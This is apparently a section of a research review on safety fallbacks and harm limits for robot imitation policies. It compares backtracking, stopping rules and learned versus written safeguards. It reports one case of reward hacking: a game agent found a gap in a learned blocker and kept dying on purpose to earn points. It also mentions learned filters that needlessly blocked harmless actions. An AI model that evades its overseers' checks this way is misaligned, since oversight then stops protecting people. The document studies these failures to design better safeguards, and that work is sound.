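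*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) presents a method for VLAs that does retrace the robot's movements. It leaves the policy unchanged and adds a failure detector much like the one in *SAFE*. When the predicted probability of failure is too high, the arm reverses its recent motion, then the policy takes over again. The system records how far the arm moved, not what the policy commanded. If the policy commands the arm to move down 5 centimetres and a table stops it after 2, reversing the command would lift the arm 3 centimetres too far.

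In simulation, on a set of ten long tasks, *Backtrack* prevented a fifth to a half of the failures.

| Policy | Success without *Backtrack* | Success with it | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

All these runs, with and without *Backtrack*, had twice the usual time limit, so the gain doesn't come from extra time. But the gain depends on the settings. With π0.5, combining a lower alarm threshold with longer retreats reduced success from 94.7% to 92.8%, which is worse than having no fallback. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the robot may have used too much of its time going backwards.

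They also give a simple formula for when such a fallback pays. If it rescues a share *c* of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share *b* of those that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

*c* × (share failing) − *b* × (share succeeding).

On one set of easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time. A fallback that rescued every failure would raise that rate by 0.8 percentage points, but spoiling 1% of the successes would lower it by almost a full point. The more reliable a robot already is, the more careful a fallback therefore has to be not to disrupt its successful runs.

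Retracing a path is probably safer than taking a direct route, because the arm passed through the same space seconds ago. But a person may have stepped into that space since. Retracing the path also doesn't put objects back, so a cup the arm knocked over on the way out may now be in its way. The gripper reverses too, so it reopens when the arm backs up past the point where it grasped something. Because the arm returns only approximately to where it was, it might release a glass a few centimetres above the table.

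Like the backtracking of Bahety and colleagues' robot, these methods can't undo an injury or a spill. Going back can prevent harm that hasn't happened yet or correct the position of the robot's own body. Pulling back the G1's foot would have spared the man the kick only if it had happened before the foot reached him.

### The stopping rule with the fallback's own risk

The simple stopping rule compared the expected harm of carrying on, *p* × *H*, with the cost of an interruption, *S*. It needs two more quantities. Let *q* be the probability that the fallback itself causes an injury, which for simplicity is as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Let *r* be the share of the original risk that remains, because the fallback is too slow or doesn't fully work. The expected cost of the fallback is then

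*S* + *q* × *H* + *r* × *p* × *H*.

The agent should fall back when this is less than *p* × *H*, or in other words when

*p* > (*S*/*H* + *q*) / (1 − *r*).

If *q* and *r* are both zero, this rule is the same as the old one. If *r* is 1, the fallback doesn't reduce the risk, so the agent should never use it.

A humanoid walking near a person can stop by sitting down or by cutting its power. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the choice changes with the risk of carrying on. Sitting down injures someone 0.5% of the time and, because it takes a while, leaves 20% of the risk of carrying on. Cutting the power removes all of that original risk, but the robot falls on someone 4% of the time. As before, an injury counts as 200 times as bad as an interruption. The table gives the expected harm of each option, in units of one interruption.

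| Option | 1% risk | 3% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| Sit down | 2.4 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| Cut the power | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The old rule would have stopped the robot at any risk above 0.5%. With these fallbacks, it should carry on up to 1.25%, sit down between 1.25% and 17.5%, and cut its power above that. With cutting the power as its only fallback, it should carry on up to 4.5%. A better fallback therefore lets the robot react to weaker signs of danger. An engineer who wants an earlier alarm may gain more by improving how the robot sits down than by improving the monitor.

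The rule compares only the options on the list, but a robot may have others. In Machine Design, Bivans recommends slowing down or taking a different route as alternatives to a full emergency stop. Slowing down leaves more of the original risk than stopping does but adds very little of its own, so it may be the best response to a weak alarm. However, engineers must test every extra option, and each one adds software that has to work in an emergency.

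### Measuring what a fallback does

Engineers need measurements of *q* and *r* to apply this rule to a real robot, and success rates don't provide them. Liu and colleagues' takeover test comes closest to providing them because it starts mid-task and counts dropped objects, but they ran it in simulation with no people in the scene. Zheng and colleagues used real robot arms and disturbed them mid-task, but recorded only whether the arms finished the task.

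A better test would start from many moments in a task, such as when the robot has a foot in the air, a pan above the stove or a knife halfway through a loaf. From each one, the robot would try every available fallback and, for comparison, also continue the task. A dummy with force sensors could stand in for a person, in front of the robot in some trials and behind it in others. The testers would count falls, drops, spills and blows, and measure the force of each blow. They should include many moments when nothing is wrong, because that is when most alarms occur, and a fallback that is harmless in a real emergency could still do a lot of damage if it is triggered often.

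To show with 95% confidence that a fallback injures someone less than 0.5% of the time, testers need about 600 trials in a row without an injury, for each fallback and each kind of situation. Simulation could cover much of this, but Ahmed and Begum found that their simulation modelled contact too favourably, and a fall is mostly contact. Testers will still have to let a 129-kilogram robot fall on a dummy many times.

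## Should harms be learned from experience or written down?

Testers can let a robot fall on a dummy 600 times without hurting anybody, but a robot that had to learn about falls while working among people could learn only from real injuries. That is a good reason to write harms down in advance. However, no list of rules covers everything that can go wrong in a kitchen. The table compares the two approaches on five points.

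| | Learned from experience | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first harm | Somebody may have to suffer it | None, if the writer foresaw it |
| Unforeseen harms | Covered if they resemble harms in the data | Covered only if a general limit happens to apply |
| Ease of inspection | People can only test it | People can read the rule, though a machine may misapply it |
| Needless stops | Avoidance spreads to harmless look-alikes | Blunt rules block harmless actions |
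| Upkeep | New data and retraining | Somebody has to notice the change and revise the rule |

### Why experience is expensive for rare harms

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without harming anyone. If each trial has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

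The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without harm, which would take a robot three weeks of non-stop work at one minute each. If one trial ends in harm, they need about 47,000 in total. If engineers then retrain the policy, the old trials are no longer direct evidence about the new one.

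One injury in 10,000 tasks isn't a very low rate, because a household robot that does 30 tasks a day would hurt somebody about once every 11 months.

Learning to recognise a rare harm takes even more experience, because the robot needs examples of it. If the harm occurs on average once in 10,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 trials contain no example. Collecting 100 examples takes about a million trials and, if nobody intervenes, causes 100 injuries. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, point out that animals can't learn every danger by suffering it, because in nature the first encounter can be fatal.

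A person who knows that boiling oil burns needs no trials to forbid a robot from carrying it past a child. But writing the rule doesn't show that the robot obeys it. The 3/*n* bound still applies to a robot with a written limit, unless engineers can prove that the limit holds and check the assumptions of the proof.

### A person who blocks the first mistakes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to let agents learn from experience without causing harm. Their agents learned video games by trial and error rather than by imitation, but the safeguard learned to imitate a person's decisions about when to step in.

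For about four hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network, called the blocker, to predict which actions the person would have stopped. The blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed.

The researchers chose one outcome in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the blocker oversaw the agents, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked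 on agents it had never overseen, including one that the researchers had rewarded for moving the paddle into the area near the bottom of the screen.

The results were worse in Road Runner, where the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not reach zero. An earlier version of the blocker had failed outright. In this game, an agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level and score more points. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The blocker probably missed this because that position looks different from the rest of the game. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of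 20.

These results are less favourable to learning than they look. A programmer could have written the Pong rule in one line, as a minimum height for the paddle. The blocker was less effective against the more varied catastrophes of Road Runner, which are the sort people want learning to handle. However, the Road Runner agent had an incentive to find gaps in the blocker because dying earned it points. A policy that only imitates has no such incentive, so a learned blocker might work better with it.

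Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising agents for catastrophic actions without blocking those actions. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything they could gain. The Pong agent kept forgetting what it had learned. After it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped choosing forbidden actions only when the researchers switched off its learning and made it always take its most probable action. Because an agent that keeps learning can forget to avoid a dangerous action, there is good reason to keep at least some limits outside the policy.

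The human labour is the product of three numbers:

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden move took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). It was this quick because the untrained agent kept attempting the move. An agent that has learned to avoid it attempts it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

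So a learned blocker takes more work to train when the agent behaves well. This is a problem for imitating agents, because a policy cloned from careful people will seldom attempt anything harmful while somebody is watching. One remedy the researchers suggested is to seek out catastrophes deliberately, for instance in simulation. Ahmed and Begum later did this by disturbing their policy in a 3D copy of the workspace.

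Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce the human labour of supervising robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems generally rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy and also decides when to return control, but a person stays ready to take over for safety.

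### Learning danger by watching others

People and animals often learn about dangers they have never suffered. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015), in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps with three groups of people. One group received electric shocks along with a picture of an angry face, a second watched somebody else receive them, and a third was only told that shocks would come with the face. All three groups learned to fear the face to a similar degree, judging by how much they sweated. According to *What can other animals tell us about human social cognition?*, monkeys show signs of fear when they watch a frightened monkey, even if they can't see what frightened it.

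A robot could use people's reactions in the same way, slowing down when someone nearby flinches or cries out, even if it can't identify the danger. Monkeys do this without engineers' help, but a robot has to be given a way to detect fear or pain and a response to it. The signal may also come too late, as with the G1, where it could have prevented a second kick but not the first.

An agent that learns about harm by watching calm demonstrators may fail to recognise danger. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment by Mineka and Cook in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes. When they later watched a frightened one, they acquired little or no fear. Recordings for behaviour cloning consist almost entirely of people performing tasks calmly and successfully, so a danger predictor trained on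 thousands of hours of cooks working next to hot oil could learn to treat the oil as harmless.

Humans also use what they have observed to decide how much effort to put into avoiding a danger. Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, showed 89 people a video in which a demonstrator experienced something unpleasant after seeing one colour but not another. The next day, after a reminder, the participants had to cross an on-screen grid 20 times, each time through one of two coloured doors. The shortest route took eight steps through the safe door and seven through the dangerous one.

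On the first crossing, 52% of participants used only the safe door and 31% only the dangerous one, while most of the others tried both. Thirteen people avoided the dangerous door every time, and six never did. Participants also chose the dangerous door more often when the whole journey was longer. The threat was mild and the detour short, so the experiment can't show how people would weigh a serious injury. Still, people can learn very different degrees of caution from the same video, so engineers who want a robot to learn caution from people would have to choose which people it should copy.

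Children learn in this way too. *Vicarious conditioned fear acquisition and extinction in child–parent dyads* reports on 83 pairs. The children, aged 8 to 12, watched videos of their parent and a stranger receiving shocks after particular cues. They later sweated more in response to those cues than to a safe one, whether the person shocked was their parent or the stranger. A robot could likewise learn from strangers' accidents, for instance by watching videos, if it could work out what caused them.

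People's beliefs about a demonstrator affect how much they learn. In *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation* (Selbing and Olsson, 2017), 43 people chose between two symbols, one with a 20% chance of an electric shock and the other with an 80% chance. Before each choice, they watched a demonstrator choose and saw whether a shock followed. The researchers told one group that the demonstrators were good at the task and the other group that they were bad at it. In fact, each group watched one demonstrator who learned well and one who chose at random.

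Participants who thought the demonstrators were incompetent made worse choices and estimated less accurately how many shocks the demonstrators had received. The demonstrators' real skill made no detectable difference. People probably paid less attention to demonstrators they thought incompetent, although those demonstrators' shocks were just as informative. Engineers risk the same mistake when they delete recordings of clumsy demonstrators, which may be very useful for training a monitor even if they are bad for training a policy.

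### Avoidance that spreads

Cameron and colleagues also tested how avoidance spreads to harmless things. Their 54 participants first learned that a circle of one size preceded an uncomfortable shock and that a circle of another size didn't. Half then read that they could cancel the shock with a mouse click, and the other half watched a film of somebody doing so. Both groups also clicked on circles of intermediate sizes, more often the closer they were to the dangerous size. Instructions and demonstration produced similar results, but all the participants had already felt the shocks.

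Avoidance can spread between things that share a meaning, as well as between things that look alike. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to sort arbitrary symbols into two groups, then learned that one symbol preceded a shock. They later avoided other symbols from the same group, even though those had never preceded a shock. Similarly, a robot that groups table knives with carving knives could refuse to lay the table after learning to avoid carving knives.

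A written limit doesn't spread in this way. A minimum distance of 30 centimetres stays 30 centimetres after an accident. But a blunt rule can cause needless stops from the start, like the rule that kept a robot from letting someone cut a banana.

Learned filters on real imitators can also block useful actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that spilled the contents of a bag while lifting it. A learned filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The filter's training data only labelled situations as failures or not, so its score gave no warning until the last moment and couldn't show which of two actions was safer. But *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) found that a single learned filter, used with both a weak and a strong imitation policy, let the strong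 one work without unnecessary interruptions.

### Covering harms that nobody foresaw

Hand-written lists do leave gaps. In *REINS* (2026), a driving planner tested in simulation had nearly twice the collision rate with hand-written rules as with rules generated by a language model. But even with the hand-written rules, it was safer than comparable planners without any such safeguard, so an incomplete list is worth having.

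Documents can fill some of the gaps. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search safety documents and draft rules for household robots. The rules covered chemical and food hazards that existing safety benchmarks had missed. Safety documents often record what people learned from earlier accidents, so written rules often come from experience too, and a robot maker that starts from them doesn't have to repeat those accidents.

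Demonstrations can also teach an agent to avoid some harms that nobody has written down. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trained a driving policy with rewards for obeying rules from the UK Highway Code, then retrained it with one rule left out at a time. Leaving out the speed rule made almost no difference, probably because the policy had already learned suitable speeds by imitation. Leaving out the rule on following distance raised violations of it from 5.9% to 8.0%, and leaving out another rule raised violations of that rule from zero to 6.1%. Engineers could use this kind of test to see which rules are worth writing.

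Learned avoidance works better for new harms that resemble old ones, such as a glass slipping from a gripper that has already dropped cups. A general physical limit is more useful when a familiar injury has a new cause. For example, a cap on the speed of a robot's limbs near people makes blows less harmful whether they result from a slip, a doctored recording or a software bug. Neither approach covers a harm that is unlike anything in the data and falls outside every limit.

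### Inspection and upkeep

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitors that check an explicit logical specification from those that rely on implicit or rule-of-thumb definitions of an error. Developers have used the second kind successfully on complicated tasks with one or two real robot arms, but the survey lists precise and general definitions of correct behaviour for such robots as a goal for future research. An explicit specification is easier for people to inspect, but for many tasks nobody has yet written a good one.

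A written rule also needs up-to-date information. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the vision-language-action model π0.5 with a filter that enforced a written collision limit, keeping the gripper away from obstacles. One version of the filter located the obstacle only at the start of each episode. The other located every object again at each step and used π0.5's internal signals to identify which one the robot was reaching for. The table shows how often the robot hit an obstacle, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks.

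| | Obstacle standing still near the target | Obstacle moving |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88% | 76% |
| Obstacle located once | 18% | 71% |
| Objects located at every step | 24% | 27% |

A filter that located the obstacle only once worked slightly better while the obstacle stood still, partly because it received the exact position from the simulator. It was almost useless when the obstacle moved. The moves took only 1.5 seconds, so a rule can quickly stop protecting people even though it is still correct.

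Learned monitors go out of date when the policy or its surroundings change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) found that one of its test systems triggered alarms even though it never left the safe region. Retraining the monitor on recorded runs removed these alarms. In the same paper's work on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the robot locked its joints after an alarm, and the researchers had to update the policy so that the robot could complete its tasks again.

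Nobody may notice that a learned alarm is out of date, because an agent that avoids something collects no evidence about it. Krypotos and colleagues describe dogs that had learned to avoid a shock by jumping a barrier when a buzzer sounded. They kept jumping long after the experimenters had switched off the shocks. Likewise, a robot that has learned to avoid a doorway because of a loose cable will never find out that somebody has fixed the cable. A written rule can become obsolete too, but its author can attach a reason and a review date, so the next engineer knows what to check.

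### Few direct comparisons

A fair comparison would test the same imitation policy with written limits, with learned avoidance, and with both. Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this, and those compare only parts of a safeguard.

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned predictor to estimate how likely hazards are and how soon they might occur, covering both hazards that involve the robot's body, such as collisions, and hazards that involve objects, such as drops. A second component then decides whether the robot should carry on, save its position as a checkpoint or return to an earlier checkpoint. *SafeLoop* tests both fixed thresholds and a learned decider for this second component, using the vision-language-action model π0 on 24 simulated tasks.

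| Safeguard | Tasks completed | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| Learned risk predictor, fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Learned risk predictor, learned decider | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Learned decider without a separate predictor | 53.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% |

The learned decider did best overall, but its lead over the fixed thresholds is small. With 384 runs per method, body hazards occurred in about 28 runs against 20, a difference that could be chance. Most of the benefit came from combining a risk predictor with a way back to safety. When the robot halted at each predicted hazard instead of returning to safety, it completed almost no tasks.

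The learned versions also used written rules. In simulation, rule-based detectors labelled the collisions and drops that the predictor learned from, and the learned decider started training as a copy of the fixed thresholds. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining the two approaches than for choosing learning over rules.

Tayal and Nambi compared two ways of teaching a policy what is dangerous. In one, a vision-language model scored each image against written criteria, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it. In the other, the policy learned only from whether a collision had occurred. Neither was clearly better. The written criteria gave a higher rate of safe completions in three of four environments, but a lower penalty for violations in only two. For a small wheeled robot, they raised safe completions from 31% to 54% but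 also raised the average penalty from 2.8 to 6.9. In a task that involved fetching objects, they reduced both.

*LabGuard* (2026) separately tested several safeguards for laboratory robots on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. A filter on the robot's movements helped most. Checks on the plan and on the meaning of the actions also reduced violations, while a risk score alone didn't improve the success rate. None of these experiments compares a written distance limit with learned avoidance when a person is within reach of the robot, the comparison that would matter most for the G1.

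### A combined design

A sensible way to combine the approaches is to write fixed limits for harms that are both severe and easy to describe, and to let the robot learn to avoid other harms within those limits. The fixed limits should include a maximum force, a minimum distance and a ban on heating batteries, because people can state these rules now and waiting for examples of the harm would be unacceptable. Learned avoidance suits slips, spills and awkward grips, which are hard to put into a formula and do little enough damage to learn from. It may make the robot more cautious than the limits require, but it must never relax them.

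Some harms are severe but hard to describe, such as damage to tissue during an operation, and the combined design does not handle them well. Engineers can use simulation or put a person in control, and if neither is good enough, they should keep the robot away from the task.

A written check can sometimes make a learned fallback provably safe. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a simulated car learns a fallback with no safety guarantee. Before the car acts, one version of the safety filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. The filter can guarantee safety by accepting the action only if the fallback then brings the car safely to a stop, because a stopped car is safe in this benchmark. This guarantee depends on an accurate simulation and would be harder to get for a walking humanoid.

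Learned alarms can also lead to new rules, but people should review each rule before it is used. A language model could draft the rules from recordings of the alarms. Wu, Zheng and colleagues used a similar method to draft rules from documents. Their model had to cite the sentences that supported each rule, and an expert then accepted, corrected or rejected it. They produced 92 approved rules in two days. For rules drafted from alarms, the reviewer would need the recordings instead of cited sentences, and a count of how often each rule would have stopped harmless actions in the past.

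The threshold for a permanent rule should probably be stricter than for a warning. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) derived explicit rules from the logs of software agents, such as a limit on how often an agent may repeat the same steps. At a strict setting, the rules caught 11.3% of failures and raised no false alarms. At a looser setting, they caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of their alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatic intervention and the looser one for alerting a person. The rules triggered too often on some other kinds of task, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a rule that works for one kind of task will work for another.

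Reviewers should also look for conflicts between rules. When *REINS* applied all its rules at once instead of selecting those relevant to the situation, collisions rose by 22% to 43%. A new rule that is sensible by itself can therefore make a robot less safe.

### The kicking robot again

For the G1, the fixed limit would block any movement that brings a foot within 30 centimetres of a person. The limit can be justified before anyone has been kicked, and it would cover both the man in the suit and the child at the public demonstration if the robot's sensors located them in time. It would need a larger margin to allow for slips, since the G1 slipped just before the kick.

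Learned avoidance alone would have been a poor choice. The man's calm kicks would have taught the robot that kicking was safe, much as the calm monkeys taught others not to fear snakes. After the accident, the robot might have learned to avoid every kick, which would have made it useless for shadow-boxing, or to avoid kicks only from the angle at which it had hit him.

Learning could still help within the distance limit. Suppose a learned monitor raises an alarm several times when the robot has missed a turn and no longer faces the way the man expects. An engineer who watches the recordings might write a rule that suspends kicks whenever the robot's direction is off by more than 20 degrees. Before making the rule permanent, the engineer would run it on hours of old sessions to count the harmless kicks it would have stopped.

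### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Researchers could build four versions of one imitation policy, with no protection, written limits, learned avoidance, or both. All four would use the same sensors. One team would write the limits and another would train the learned avoidance, each with the same budget and list of known hazards. A third team would prepare further hazards and keep them secret until both safeguards were finished.

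The researchers would count needless stops and harms, including those during training, as well as the hours people spent writing, labelling and reviewing. They would then change the room or the robot's gripper and measure how much work it took to make each version safe again. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should judge an alarm together with the action it triggers, because an alarm is useful only if an effective action is still available and worth taking. The experiment should therefore use the same fallback actions for every version, or test each combination of alarm and fallback.

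If learned avoidance prevented many more of the secret hazards than the written limits did, without causing more needless stops, that would be strong evidence for relying on it more. If it prevented no more of them, it would be hard to justify, because it takes more resources and is harder to inspect. It would also count against the design recommended here if combining the two did no better than written limits alone.

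Testing for rare harms would require a large experiment. Showing that a single version harms people in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials takes 30,000 trials without harm, so the three protected versions would need 90,000. At one minute per trial, ten robots running day and night would take a little over six days, plus time for repairs and for resetting the room. This is feasible with dummies, at least for a single task.
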